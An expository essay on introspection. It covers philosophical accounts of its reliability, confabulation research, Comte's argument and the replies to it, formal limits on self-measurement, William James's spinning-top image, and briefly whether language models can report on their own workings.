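# Introspection in humans and machines: how reliable it is, and why William James thought it elusive

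## What introspection is, and what it would mean for it to be reliable

Introspection is learning about one's own present or very recent mental states and processes in a way that no one else can. Someone who notices a headache coming on, or realises halfway through a friend's story that she has stopped believing it, normally does so by introspection. Learning about one's own mind from a mirror, a brain scan or the pattern of one's past behaviour is not introspection, because an outsider could use the same evidence. The word comes from the Latin for "looking into", and in 1690 John Locke wrote of an "internal Sense" that resembles the outer ones. Psychologists built laboratory methods on introspection in the late nineteenth century. Behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only stimuli and responses, had pushed it to the margins by the 1930s, but its use has partly revived with the scientific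 study of consciousness.

Philosophers and psychologists have never agreed on how far to trust introspection. René Descartes held that some of a person's judgments about her own mind cannot be false. William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, thought that parts of thought disappear when examined, and compared trying to catch them to seizing a spinning top to catch its motion. Recently, researchers have begun to test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can report anything true about their own workings. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "introspection" and "reliable".

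### What counts as introspection

A shopper feels two shirts, finds that one feels softer, prefers it, and tells her companion that she wants it because it is softer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that most philosophers of mind would require before calling any of her self-knowledge introspective. First, it must be about the mind. "This feels soft to me" qualifies, but "this cotton is soft" is a judgment about a shirt. Second, it must be about her own mind, and come from a process that could not tell her about anyone else's in the same way. If she noticed that she kept going back to the shirt and inferred that she liked it, she would be using a method that works equally well on her companion. Third, it must be about the present or the very recent past. Tomorrow she may introspect a memory of preferring the shirt, but not the preference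 she had in the shop. Everyday speech is looser about time, and people will call it introspection when they brood on why they left someone last month.

Philosophers disagree about three further conditions. One is directness, which requires that the judgment not rest on an inference from facts about the outside world. Gareth Evans observed that a person who is asked "Do you think there will be a third world war?" thinks about the state of the world, and hardly about herself. Byrne (2011), in *Transparency, Belief, Intention*, turns this observation into a rule of inference: from the premise *p*, conclude "I believe that *p*". The premise does not support the conclusion, since the fact that it is raining is no evidence that anyone believes it. But anyone who reasons from a premise believes it, so the conclusion is true even when the premise is false. The rule does not work for other people's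 beliefs, because there are many truths they do not believe. If Byrne is right, the shopper finds out whether she believes the shirt is cotton by feeling the shirt, and a strict demand for directness would exclude one of the most common ways people know their own beliefs.

Another disputed condition is detection, which requires that the state exist before the judgment and that the judgment causally depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that fails this condition, in which someone says silently, "I am saying to myself in silent inner speech, 'haecceities of applesauce'", with no idea beforehand how the sentence will end. The statement is true and the speaker knows it, but only because saying it made it true. The same could easily happen in the shop if the shopper has no preference until her companion asks, and makes up her mind in the act of answering. "I prefer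 this one" is then correct but carries no information about any earlier state. Detection is probably the most important of the disputed conditions for anyone who wants to use self-reports as evidence.

The remaining condition is effort. On this view, introspection takes a special act of reflection, so one part of the brain constantly monitoring another in the background does not count. Philosophers who think all consciousness consists in some such monitoring reject this condition.

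### Experience, attitude and cause

The shopper's remarks to her companion are about three different things. "It feels soft" reports a present experience. "I prefer it" reports an attitude. Attitudes also include beliefs, desires and intentions, and they can persist while she is thinking about something else. "I want it because it is softer" is a claim about the mental process that caused her preference. It implies that she would have chosen differently if the other shirt had been softer, which she can't learn just by touching the shirts or briefly examining her thoughts.

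Nobody thinks that introspection reaches everything in the mind. Listeners cannot observe how they pick out the separate sounds of speech. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, borrow a similar example from the psychologist George Miller. A person asked "What is your mother's maiden name?" answers at once, but if asked how she did it, she can only reply that the name came to her. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people also cannot observe how they judge, choose and solve problems, even though they can give fluent explanations. But they allowed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that people know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty.

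Many philosophers have concluded that causes were never a proper target of introspection, so errors about them don't count against it. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* objects that this concedes too much. A person who deliberately reasons her way to a conclusion seems to know that she reached it by reasoning, and to know it in a way that nobody else can. The paper also cites experiments in which people could sometimes tell how they had guided their attention during a visual search. Whether introspection can reveal some causes is therefore open to argument, but evidence that people misreport causes still does not show that they misreport experiences, and accurate reports of experience are no reason to trust people's explanations.

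### From infallible to merely reliable

Alston complained in *Varieties of Privileged Access* (1971) that philosophers on both sides had paid too little attention to the differences between the advantages a person might have over others in knowing her own mind. The table lists the most important claims for a judgment of the form "I am in state M".

| Claim | What it amounts to | What would refute it |
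|---|---|---|
| Infallible | If I judge that I am in M, I cannot be wrong | One possible false judgment |
| Incorrigible | If I judge that I am in M, nobody else can show that I am wrong | One possible case where an outsider shows it |
| Self-intimating | If I am in M, I cannot fail to judge that I am | One possible state that escapes its owner |
| Privileged | I know whether I am in M better than an outsider could infer from the same evidence | Outsiders who do just as well |
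| Reliable | Under stated conditions, I am right more often than not | A worse record under those conditions |

Infallibility rules out error and self-intimation rules out ignorance, so a person could enjoy either without the other. Incorrigibility is weaker than infallibility, since the shopper might be wrong in a way that no one could ever demonstrate. (The vocabulary is untidy, and several authors write "incorrigible" where they mean infallible.)

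The case for infallibility is strongest for a narrow class of judgments. The thought that I am thinking of a pink elephant contains a thought of a pink elephant, so it can hardly be false. Some philosophers make the same argument for experience. If the shopper attends to the feel of the cloth and judges only that it feels like *this*, the word "this" picks out whatever she is feeling, so it seems she can't be mistaken. But her companion learns nothing from such a judgment. McKilliam notes in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that there is near-consensus that error becomes possible once people sort their experiences into categories and describe them to others. If the shopper says the cloth feels silky, she is comparing the experience with other experiences, and she can get the comparison wrong.

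A story that philosophers credit to Rogers Albritton shows how someone might be wrong about being in pain. Members of a fraternity show a student a razor, blindfold him and tell him that they are about to draw it across his throat. He feels something and cries out, believing for a moment that he is in pain. Then he decides that the sensation was only one of cold, and when the blindfold comes off he sees an icicle. A defender of infallibility can reply that the student's belief came from what the others had told him, not from introspection. *The Evil Demon in the Lab* answers with a more reflective student, who also judges, by introspection, that his belief about the pain came from introspection. If the defender is right about the belief, this further judgment is an introspective error. The answer works only if people can introspect whether they are introspecting. A stubborn defender could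 deny that they can, but would then have to say that people have no inside knowledge of when they are introspecting.

The strong claims look even weaker when applied to attitudes. Alston describes an overprotective mother who keeps her daughter at home to stop her from becoming a rival, but who sincerely says that she only wants to keep the girl from harm. The mother has a desire she does not know about and credits herself with a motive she largely lacks, and other people may be able to show this. The example counts against the strong claims even if one distrusts its psychoanalytic reading, because such mistakes only have to be possible for those claims to be false.

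Privilege is a more modest idea, because it requires only that a person know his own mental states better than he knows other people's. Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, gives the example of a novice astronomer who is poor at knowing whether he is seeing a planet, since he mistakes the pole star for Venus. He will still do worse at telling whether a colleague sees one, because her eyes may be shut or her telescope may point somewhere else. He therefore has privileged access to what he sees, even though he is often wrong about it. Byrne separates privilege from peculiar access, which means having a method that works only in one's own case. A clairvoyant whose predictions of horse races pop into his head has a method that nobody else can use, but he may be wrong about most of the races.

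A self-report can also be accurate without privilege. Nisbett and Wilson hold that people often explain their choices by applying a general theory about what makes people choose things, and that the theory is sometimes right. Suppose our shopper takes the cheaper of two similar shirts and says that the price decided it. She is probably correct, but any bystander who had read the price tags could say the same, so her accuracy isn't evidence that she looked inward. Testing for that requires an outside-observer comparison, which checks whether people describe themselves more accurately than an outsider with the same public evidence does. Without the same evidence, the shopper could predict her next purchase better than a stranger can just because she remembers the last fifty shirts she bought.

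Calling introspection reliable means little until someone states the conditions. *Calibrating Introspection* (Spener, 2015) quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who calls this the problem of calibration and asks under what circumstances introspection works and for which kinds of content. In one of Spener's examples, a person who reflects too hastily may conclude that she is exhausted and low when she is really just hungry. That doesn't mean she would be wrong about a pounding headache.

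### Confabulation

People who don't know why they did something seldom say so. Often they confabulate, which is psychologists' term for giving a false account of oneself and believing it, without being aware of making it up. The term was first used in clinical work. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with memory loss from damage to the frontal part of his brain, who believes the false things he says about his life. He says that he has been married for four months, when he has been married for thirty years. When asked how he then has four children, he says that they are adopted, which they are not.

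Bortolotti would define confabulation by its lack of grounding in the relevant evidence rather than by its falsity, since an ungrounded story can be true by luck, though in practice most confabulations are false. To show what goes wrong in ordinary cases, she draws on a study in which Nisbett and Wilson had shoppers choose among identical stockings. She imagines three people who each take the rightmost pair and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because it looked brightest to her, so her explanation of her choice is correct even though the stockings were identical. Roberto chose the pair because of its position and came up with the brightness only when asked to explain. He confabulates, and he now also has a false belief about the stockings. Swati also chose by position, but she takes the question as a request for a good reason to choose a pair of stockings,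 and gives one without trying to describe how she made her choice.

Only Roberto's case is a plain failure of self-explanation, but all three say the same thing, so a researcher who has only their words cannot tell which of them she is talking to.

### Why accuracy is hard to measure

Checking a self-report requires knowing the right answer from another source, and for experiences there may be none. McKilliam points out that two people who disagree about the temperature of a swimming pool can both put a foot in the same water, but no two people can introspect the same mind. Most people say that picturing their house is a little like faintly seeing it, while some say that they have no such visual experience. Either group may be mistaken, or both may be correctly describing different kinds of mind. They may not even disagree, because what one person in an experiment calls a "brief glimpse"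 another may call seeing nothing. Medicine has the same difficulty with pain, because no physiological measure is trusted enough to overrule a patient who says that it hurts.

Michel argues in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* that sceptics make too much of this, because scientists can correct one imperfect measure with another. People first accepted thermometers because they agreed with sensations of hot and cold, and now trust them over those sensations. McKilliam accepts the conclusion but finds the comparison too easy. Lukewarm water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other, but it can't be both, so the sensations conflict even without a thermometer. Two people who describe their imagery differently, however, may both be right. He proposes a slower method, in which researchers look for the explanation that best fits the reports, behaviour and brain data together, and revise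 it as evidence accumulates.

Spener suggests judging introspection by what it enables people to do. We assume a sighted person sees the street correctly because this helps explain how she regularly finds her way home. Similarly, we may trust an introspective judgment when its accuracy helps explain an ability.

People's reports of why they made a choice are easier to check than their reports of what they experience, because an experimenter can control the possible causes of a choice. For example, she can place the softer of two shirts at one end of a rack for half of her shoppers and at the other end for the rest, test whether position affects which shirt they choose, and compare the result with the reasons they give. Even this measures the accuracy of the group's reports rather than any one person's. If position sways a third of the shoppers, the others may be right when they say they chose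 a shirt for its softness.

### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple calculations whose numerical settings a training program adjusts until the network predicts text well. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the lists, drawing on earlier tokens, and after the last layer the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations. The model answers questions about itself through this same process, and its answers may only repeat what people in the training text tend to write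 about themselves. But researchers with access to the network can record every activation, change some of them and run the model again on the same input, which nobody can do with a human brain. They still have to work out what a given pattern of activations represents.

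## Whether a mind can observe its own thinking while it thinks

In 1830 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that a mind cannot observe its own thinking while it thinks, because it is already busy with the thinking it would have to observe. On his view, a woman adding up three $19 meals in her head cannot also watch how she does it. Many of the first experimental psychologists developed their accounts of introspection partly in answer to him.

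### Comte's argument

In the translation that James printed in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the core of the argument runs as follows:

1. Observation requires an observer distinct from what it observes.
2. When a person reasons, the organ that reasons is the same organ that would have to observe the reasoning.
3. So nobody can observe her own reasoning while it is going on.

"The thinker cannot divide himself into two", Comte wrote, with one half reasoning and the other half looking on.

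The claim about the organ is anatomical, and Comte treated it that way. He allowed that people might observe their own passions, because he believed that the organs of passion are separate from the organs of observation. He didn't expect them to learn much, since anyone feeling a strong passion is in no state to observe it, and he thought it better to study passions from outside. But his exception implies that a creature with the right organs could observe itself.

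Comte also thought that the philosophers who recommended introspection gave self-defeating advice. They told the student to shut out the senses and stop all intellectual work, because even a simple calculation would interfere with looking inward. But once the mind stops working, there is no thinking left to observe. On this account, the woman in the restaurant can't observe herself doing the sum, because she would have to stop doing it to look inward.

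Comte's last complaint was that two thousand years of looking inward had not produced one proposition that everyone accepted. James thought that Comte could hardly have known the English psychology of his time, knew nothing of the German, and probably had in mind scholastic doctrines about the faculties and free will. In any case, a poor record would prove less than Comte's argument that an organ cannot observe itself, because the observers might only have been careless.

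### Memory, awareness and training

John Stuart Mill replied that a person can study a thought from memory just after having it. After the woman reaches $57, she recalls that she tripled 20 and subtracted 3. Her mind does the calculation first and examines it afterward, so it doesn't have to split in two. Psychologists call this retrospection, and Comte's argument doesn't rule it out.

But if the woman had been wholly unaware of tripling 20, she would have nothing to recall a second later and could only guess at her method from the answer. Mill seems to have seen this problem, because he did not rely on memory alone. In the passage James quotes, Mill says we know our reasonings "either at the very time, or by memory the moment after", and adds that we can directly observe whatever we are directly aware of. This addition is the weak part of his reply, because a person can be dimly aware of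 a refrigerator's hum all evening without ever observing it. The woman could be aware of her own calculating in the same way.

Retrospection also takes some self-restraint. The woman must not examine her thinking until she has finished the sum, which is hard if she knows that somebody is about to question her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some later researchers avoided this problem by giving people beepers that sound at long intervals during an ordinary day. The beep comes as a surprise, so nobody is waiting to inspect the thought it interrupts.

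In 1874, the German philosopher Franz Brentano distinguished awareness from observation. He defined observing something as giving it full attention in order to grasp it accurately. He agreed with Comte that nobody can observe a thought without disturbing it, since doing so diverts attention from the thinking. But he held that people also have an awareness of their thoughts that requires no attention, which he called inner perception. While the woman attends to the prices, she is incidentally aware that she is calculating. Brentano believed that every conscious act includes some awareness of itself, so hearing a sound includes being aware of hearing it. If so, Comte was wrong to require a separate observer.

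This may well be true, but it is of little use to a psychologist. Brentano admitted that inner perception lacks the advantages of attention and recommended combining it with memory. James put the point more strongly, writing that if merely having feelings were enough, "babies in the cradle would be psychologists, and infallible ones". A psychologist has to name mental states, compare them and trace how they are related, and James agreed with Comte that a state must be past before anyone can do this, though he accepted Mill's remedy. Brentano also held that inner perception cannot be mistaken, but like other claims of infallibility, this one would not extend to the woman's descriptions of what she was aware of. Brentano's reply does explain, as Mill's did not, how a thought that nobody was observing could leave something for memory to examine.

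Wilhelm Wundt, a leader of the new experimental psychology in Germany, was less willing to depend on memory. He objected that psychologists who rely only on memory cannot discover anything they failed to remember. They may also mix in something foreign, as the woman would if she recalled a step from yesterday's bill. Wundt accepted that attention often disturbs the process it is turned on, but not that it always does. He said that the experience of seeing red is more or less the same whether or not the person is introspecting it. He thought that the basic processes of memory, feeling and will were also simple enough to examine as they happen, if the observer had enough practice. Wundt reportedly gave no credit to observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials. His American contemporary Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual.

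It is hard to see how Wundt could have known that red looks the same to someone who isn't introspecting. He couldn't have compared the two by introspection, because he would have had to introspect the red he was not introspecting. He could have relied on memory, whose faults he had just listed, or on some outside measure, such as whether people perform a task differently when they also observe themselves doing it. Wundt needed experiments of that kind to support his claim, and psychologists have since run them.

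Practice may make observers quicker and more consistent, but it may also teach them what researchers in their laboratory expect to find, so it doesn't settle whether people can observe their own thinking as it happens. By the early twentieth century, introspective psychologists still couldn't agree on whether people can think without images.

Wundt also conceded most of what mattered to Comte. He thought introspection could study only simple mental processes, and that psychologists had to approach the rest of the mind through language, myth, culture and the development of children and animals. He and Comte may have largely agreed about whether a person can observe their own thinking while doing a sum in a restaurant.

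### One organ or many

A typist often feels that she has hit the wrong key before she looks at the screen. In laboratory tasks with fast key presses, people correct many of their own errors without any feedback, and electrodes on the scalp record a distinctive signal within about a tenth of a second of the mistake. People are also usually right more often when they say they are sure of a judgment. So the brain has processes that respond to how well its other processes are going, some of them almost at once.

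This evidence is compatible with Comte's demand for a distinct observer, since the process that registers the typist's slip can differ from the one that moved her finger. But it undermines his claim that the thinker is a single organ. A brain has many parts that do different work at the same time, so the thinker does not have to divide himself in two. By the reasoning Comte applied to the passions, some self-observation should also be possible for thought.

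This kind of self-observation is fairly limited, though. The typist learns that something went wrong, and perhaps which finger was at fault, but nothing about how her brain selected the movement. A feeling of confidence can likewise come from a cue such as how quickly the answer arrived, and then it reveals little about the reasoning. Constant background monitoring also fails the effort condition, so many philosophers would not call it introspection. To describe the error rather than just vaguely sense it, the typist has to turn her attention to it, which leaves less for typing. Comte's anatomy was wrong, and so, probably, was his claim that self-observation is impossible, but observing a thought may still interfere with it.

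### Why the latest thought always escapes

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle restated the worry in terms of attention in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). To introspect while adding up prices, a woman would have to attend to the prices and also to her own attending. Ryle noticed that many people who are confident that they introspect become less so when they realise that it would require two acts of attention at once. Even if they can do this, there must be a limit to how many things a person can attend to at the same time. If the limit is three, an introspection that uses all three acts of attention cannot itself be introspected, because that would take a fourth. People must therefore learn about some of their mental processes in another way, if they learn about them at all.

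Ryle went on to question whether anyone ever learns about her mind by introspection. That doesn't follow, just as being unable to see the backs of our heads doesn't mean we can't see our hands. His better reason for preferring retrospection came from David Hume. Nobody can calmly examine her own panic or fury, because a calm person is not panicking or furious. We have to study these states afterwards, yet Ryle pointed out that we know no less about panic than about calmer states. Memory may therefore be good enough for studying the calmer states too. He thought that much of what people call introspection is really retrospection, as when someone catches herself daydreaming shortly after she has begun. He also conceded that memories fade, and that even with a vivid memory, a person may not know whether yesterday's twinge was compassion or guilt.

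Ryle's better-known argument, about what he called the "systematic elusiveness" of "I", does not depend on how much attention people have. He wrote that self-commentary is "logically condemned to eternal penultimacy". Suppose a woman thinks, "I am rounding up." Her thought is a comment on the rounding, but it leaves out the making of that comment. She can go on to think, "I was just telling myself that I was rounding up." This covers the earlier comment but leaves out the new one. However long she continues, she will not yet have commented on her latest comment.

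He illustrated this with a singing-master who mocks a pupil by repeating each of the pupil's words in an exaggerated voice. The master then decides to treat his own singing the same way, including his mockery. He sings one word, mimics it, then has to mimic the mimicry, so he never reaches the second word of the song. Singing faster doesn't help, because there is always one noise he has yet to mimic, although he does eventually mimic each one. Similarly, a diarist has to wait until a later entry to record everything about writing tonight's last one.

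Ryle's claim that no act can be its own subject is too strong if taken literally. "This sentence has five words" is a true sentence about itself, and a diarist can write "I am writing this in bed". Similarly, someone who thinks "I am now thinking" is right about that very thought. These examples don't refute a narrower claim, though. A diary entry cannot include a full account of how it was written, because each detail the diarist adds is more writing to account for.

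The omission matters most when people predict their own actions. If the woman predicts that she will leave a small tip, the prediction may embarrass her into leaving a large one, and she could not have allowed for the effect of a prediction she had not finished making. Ryle added that other people might still predict what she will do, and that she may be able to explain it afterward. The omission hardly matters when she reports on something finished, because she can correctly say that she tripled 20 without describing how she came to say so. Ryle thought the limit also explains, without supposing a hidden self, why a person's present self seems to slip away whenever she tries to grasp it, while last year's self does not.

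### The limit as a matter of counting

Ryle was describing acts that follow one another, but a related limit applies at a single instant to anything made of parts. Suppose a system has three parts, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, so that the whole has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Let C be the register, the part whose value is the system's report on itself. C has only two possible readings, so different states of the whole must share a reading.

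| Reading of C | States of the whole system (A, B, C) that have this reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 010, 100, 110 |
| 1 | 001, 011, 101, 111 |

Anyone who can see only the register C is left with four possibilities, whatever it reads. But C can still be accurate. Suppose a mechanism sets C to match A. A reading of 0 then correctly indicates that A is 0, although it carries no information about B. A moment later, the mechanism can set C to match B instead. If the observer has written down the first reading and A and B have not changed, she now has a correct record of both, even though C could not have displayed them at the same time.

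A larger register would still give the same reading in different states of the system. We could add a fourth part, D, and have C copy A while D copies B. If both copies succeed, the register's reading determines the state of the whole system. But the system now has sixteen states and the register has only four readings. The reading "C is 0 and D is 1" occurs in four states, and in three of them at least one copy is wrong. An engineer could add more parts to check the copying, but those would also belong to the system and could also fail.

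A system of *n* two-valued parts, *k* of which form a register, has 2ⁿ states and 2ᵏ readings, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states share each reading. Enlarging the register by adding new parts to the system increases *n* and *k* equally, so the number of states that share a reading does not change. Each state has its own reading only if the register is the whole system. The reading is then the state of the system itself, and there is no separate part to report on the rest.

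Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved the much more general result that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. An observer here is any physical thing that ends up carrying a record of what it measures, such as a thermometer. The theorem holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether the system develops by fixed laws or partly by chance.

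*Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (Mayburov, 2012) explains why an observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of the system's states. For any state of the whole system, the observer has its own state, which physicists call the restriction of the whole state to the observer. In the three-part example, the restriction of the state 010 to the register C is 0. Anything the observer records in a measurement must show up in its own state. So if two states of the whole have the same restriction, the observer's record is the same in both and cannot distinguish them. Such pairs exist whenever the system contains something besides the observer. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the classical explanation that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the whole system.

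The theorem establishes that some states will look alike from inside, but not that the differences between them matter to the person. Two states of the woman's brain that differ only in the position of one molecule count as different under the theorem, but confusing them would not be poor introspection. The theorem also concerns only present states. An outside observer can distinguish states that look alike from inside and tell the system later which one it was in.

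The theorem also does not support the claim by Comte's followers that self-observation interferes with thought. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) illustrates the separate problem of disturbance with two coupled pendulums. A very light pendulum can measure a very heavy one by responding to its motion while hardly affecting it. Classical physics puts no lower bound on the disturbance, though quantum physics does. The counting argument would hold even with no disturbance at all, because the register C would still have only two readings for eight states.

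Other proofs reach similar conclusions by different methods. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) derives severe restrictions on self-observation from a general model of how physical systems interact. It also finds that giving more powers to the component that monitors the rest of the system does not remove these restrictions.

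*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2005) uses a relative of the liar paradox to argue that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. Suppose an observer could correctly answer every yes-or-no question about its own state, including whether it observes correctly. Aerts requires that the observer could also operate with its answers reversed, because a "yes" is uninformative if the observer would have given it regardless of the facts. In the reversed condition, the observer is not observing correctly, so the right answer is "no". But if it answers "no", it has observed correctly after all and should have answered "yes". Aerts accepts that real observers may still be highly reliable about many of their properties. A second observer can also check the first, though it cannot certify itself.

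A system can contain a complete description of its own design. Programmers, for example, have written short programs that print their own text. Calude, Campbell and colleagues, in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, trace the point to the mathematician John von Neumann, who used DNA as a model when he studied machines that build copies of themselves. A finite system can store such a description and even use it to simulate itself if something outside supplies it, but in general the system cannot work out the description by inspecting itself. A description of the design also doesn't record what the system is doing at any given moment.

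No finite system can keep a complete running record of its own states, because no part of it can always show exactly which state the whole is in at that moment. The woman in the restaurant only wanted to know how she got to $57. She can be right that she tripled 20 and took off 3, even though she reports it a second late and leaves out nearly everything else her brain was doing.

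## William James on the spinning top and the parts of thought that escape observation

James accepted that people can examine most of their thoughts a moment after having them. But he believed that some parts of thought are very hard to catch even then, and that psychologists had built mistaken theories of the mind by leaving those parts out. He first argued this in "On Some Omissions of Introspective Psychology", published in the journal *Mind* in January 1884, where he promised to show what "immense tracts of our inner life" the leading authorities overlooked or falsified. Six years later he reused much of the article in chapter IX of *The Principles of Psychology*. The spinning top passage appears in both, and again almost word for word in "The Stream of Consciousness", a chapter of his shorter textbook of 1892.

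### Flights and perchings

James wrote that consciousness, like a bird's life, alternates between flights and perchings. Suppose a man tells a friend, "I'd love to come to dinner, but the babysitter cancelled." He may picture the dinner and then the babysitter. James called such resting places the substantive parts of thought. They are usually images or words, and James thought a person could hold one in mind and examine it for as long as he liked. Between the two pictures, as the man says "but", he senses that an obstacle is coming, although he is not yet picturing one. James called such passages the transitive parts. They go by quickly, and during them a person is mostly aware of how one thing relates to another.

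James attributed the difference to speed. He believed that the brain never stops changing and that consciousness changes with it, so a resting place is only a stretch of slow change.

He also held that people feel relations as literally as they feel cold. On his view, we should talk of a feeling of "if" or "but" as readily as a feeling of blue, and only linguistic habit stops us. He credited a few earlier writers with noticing these feelings, among them Herbert Spencer, who described a relation as the momentary feeling that comes with passing from one conspicuous feeling to the next. James objected that Spencer seemed to confine relations to these transitions. People can also feel a relation at rest, as when someone sees that one cup is to the left of another.

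Most philosophers had ignored or denied such feelings, and James divided these philosophers into two camps. Sensationalists such as Hume looked inward, found sensations and images but nothing that corresponded to "if" or "but", and concluded that nobody has feelings of relation. Hume even doubted that most relations exist outside the mind. Intellectualists such as T. H. Green were sure that people know real relations but agreed that this knowledge could not come from feeling, so they credited it to a separate power of Reason. James thought both camps had mistaken the difficulty of observing these feelings for proof that they did not exist.

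### The top, the gas light and the snowflake

Suppose the man wants to know what it was like when his thought turned at "but". If he stops there, his thought is no longer moving toward the next idea, and he finds only the sound of the word. If he finishes the sentence and looks back, he is now thinking about the babysitter, and this thought is so much stronger and steadier that he barely notices how he reached it. James pointed out that people who have reached a conclusion have forgotten most of the steps, and that a speaker can rarely repeat his exact words a moment later, though he can easily say the same thing in other words. James also quotes Wundt, who warned that dim and involuntary processes almost entirely elude introspection for the same two reasons, interference and forgetting.

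James compared stopping a thought to examine it to "seizing a spinning top to catch its motion". Seizing the top leaves it intact but ends the motion. Similarly, someone who stops at "but" still has the word but has lost its function in the sentence. However, anyone can see a top's motion by watching it without touching it. If transitive thoughts are like tops, a lighter kind of attention might be able to follow them.

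In his next, less hopeful comparison, James wrote that introspecting a transition is like "trying to turn up the gas quickly enough to see how the darkness looks". Turning it up faster would not help, because the observer needs light to see and any light removes some of the darkness. If attention does the same to a transitive thought, then no amount of care or practice will let anyone attend to one.

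James also compared interrupting a thought to catching a snow crystal in a warm hand, where it becomes a drop of water. He said that people who interrupt a thought usually catch the last word they were saying, "statically taken". A person who reports that his thinking consists of words may therefore be describing what his thoughts turn into when he interrupts them. For self-reports used as evidence, this is worse than catching nothing, because it produces a detailed and sincere report of the wrong thing.

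James moved from one comparison to another without saying that they differ. They can't all be exactly right, since a lighter touch would help someone observe the top's motion but wouldn't help them see the darkness. The best comparison depends on what attention does to a thought, and James had no experiment to settle the question.

James applied them only to the transitive parts of thought, so none of them is an argument against introspection in general. In the same chapter he said that people can contemplate a mental image without changing it. The man could keep his picture of the dinner in mind and describe the table. James wrote that transitions are very difficult to observe, but that people can still glimpse them in flight. When he published the passage in 1884, he opened it by calling this "the first difficulty of introspection", which suggests that he already had others in mind.

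### Difficulties with naming

Chapter VII of the *Principles* describes several difficulties that affect the resting places too. James agreed with Comte that people can name only their past states, and he applied this even to remarks such as "I am angry", which seem to express a feeling and report it at the same time. When a woman says this, James argued, her present state is saying that she is angry, and naming the anger has already weakened it a little. In a footnote he took some of this back. If her anger began before the remark and continues after it, even slightly weakened, she runs little practical risk of error, and James thought that such prompt judgments were probably very reliable. The man's sense of an obstacle at "but" is over before he can name it, so he has no continuing feeling to keep his report accurate.

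James was also less confident about weak feelings and comparisons between feelings. He asked who could be sure of the order of feelings in rapid succession, or whether an object feels larger against the back or the cheek. He doubted that anyone could list all the ingredients of anger.

Vocabulary also makes introspection harder. People developed language mainly to talk about the outside world, so they describe even their sensations by what usually causes them, such as the smell of violets. James warned that people who lack a word for a feeling suppose that they don't have it. Philosophers had often warned of the opposite mistake, believing that something exists because there is a noun for it. Relations are especially likely to lack names because there are so many of them. James quotes the French philosopher Laromiguière, who observed that feelings of relation must vastly outnumber sensations.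 Ten sensations, for example, can form 45 different pairs.

James's best-known warning was about the "psychologist's fallacy", in which a psychologist confuses what he knows about a mental state with what the person in that state is aware of. For example, when thunder follows a silence, the psychologist knows that the silence came first and then the noise, so he assumes that the listener had two separate experiences with a break between them. James thought that the listener hears thunder breaking in on silence, and that her experience of the thunder includes the silence that has just ended. The psychologist may also wrongly assume that a mental state is conscious of itself in the way that he is conscious of it. A child may envy her brother without realizing that her feeling is envy.

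People can commit the same fallacy about themselves. Someone who looks back on her own thought is in the psychologist's position, because she now knows how the thought turned out and may assume that she knew it at the time.

### Looking for the self that thinks

In chapter X, James tried to observe the part of himself that attends, agrees, refuses and makes an effort. He believed everyone feels they have such an active centre. He could describe his own in general terms as a constant play of welcoming and resisting. But whenever he turned his attention round fast enough to catch one of these acts, he could distinctly feel only "some bodily process", usually in his head. When he thought in visual terms, he felt pressures and movements in his eyeballs. When he tried to remember something, his eyes seemed to roll outwards and upwards. When he agreed with an idea, he felt his throat open to let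 the breath pass, and when he made an effort, he felt his jaw tighten.

This might mean that what people call mental activity is, as far as they can feel it, only bodily sensation. James explored that hypothesis but did not commit to it. He said that these movements were only the parts he felt most distinctly, that there were dimmer parts he could not yet define, and that other people might find something different in themselves.

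James had good reason for caution, given what he had written in chapter IX. A tightness in the throat is a sensation, which a person can hold and examine. If an act of agreement is a flight, interrupting it should leave something static, and the feeling in his throat may be what remained of the agreement, as the drop is what remains of the snowflake. He may also have caught the act correctly, and the dim remainder may have been more of the same bodily feeling. Looking inward again would not settle the question, because he would notice his throat in either case.

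### How James could know about what he could not observe

If people cannot examine the transitive parts of thought, it is fair to ask why anyone should believe in them. James expected doubting psychologists to challenge him to produce a transitive state, and he said this was as unfair as the ancient philosopher Zeno's treatment of people who believed in motion. Zeno asked them where an arrow is while it moves. At any instant it is in just one place, so it seems never to be moving, and they had no quick answer.

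James was right that failing to display something on demand does not disprove it, but this only answers an objection to his claim that we feel the transitions between thoughts. We believe that arrows move because we see one in the bow and later see it in the target. The man's thought also began with the dinner and ended with the babysitter, so something must have taken him from one to the other, but that doesn't show that he felt it happen.

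James knew that some psychologists would deny he had felt such tendencies in his own thought. They believed that consciousness contains only definite images, and that one image may call up another so quickly that people later think they felt the second one coming. On their view, the first image does tend to call up the second, but this is a fact for an outside psychologist to discover, not something the thinker is aware of. In effect, they were accusing James of the psychologist's fallacy, which he himself had described.

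James's best reply is the experience of trying to recall a forgotten name. He called the gap where the name should be "intensely active". If somebody suggests a wrong name, the person trying to remember rejects it at once. She may sense the right name's rhythm, or how it begins, without being able to say it. James added that the gap feels different for different names. Searching for "Spalding" felt quite different to him from searching for "Bowles".

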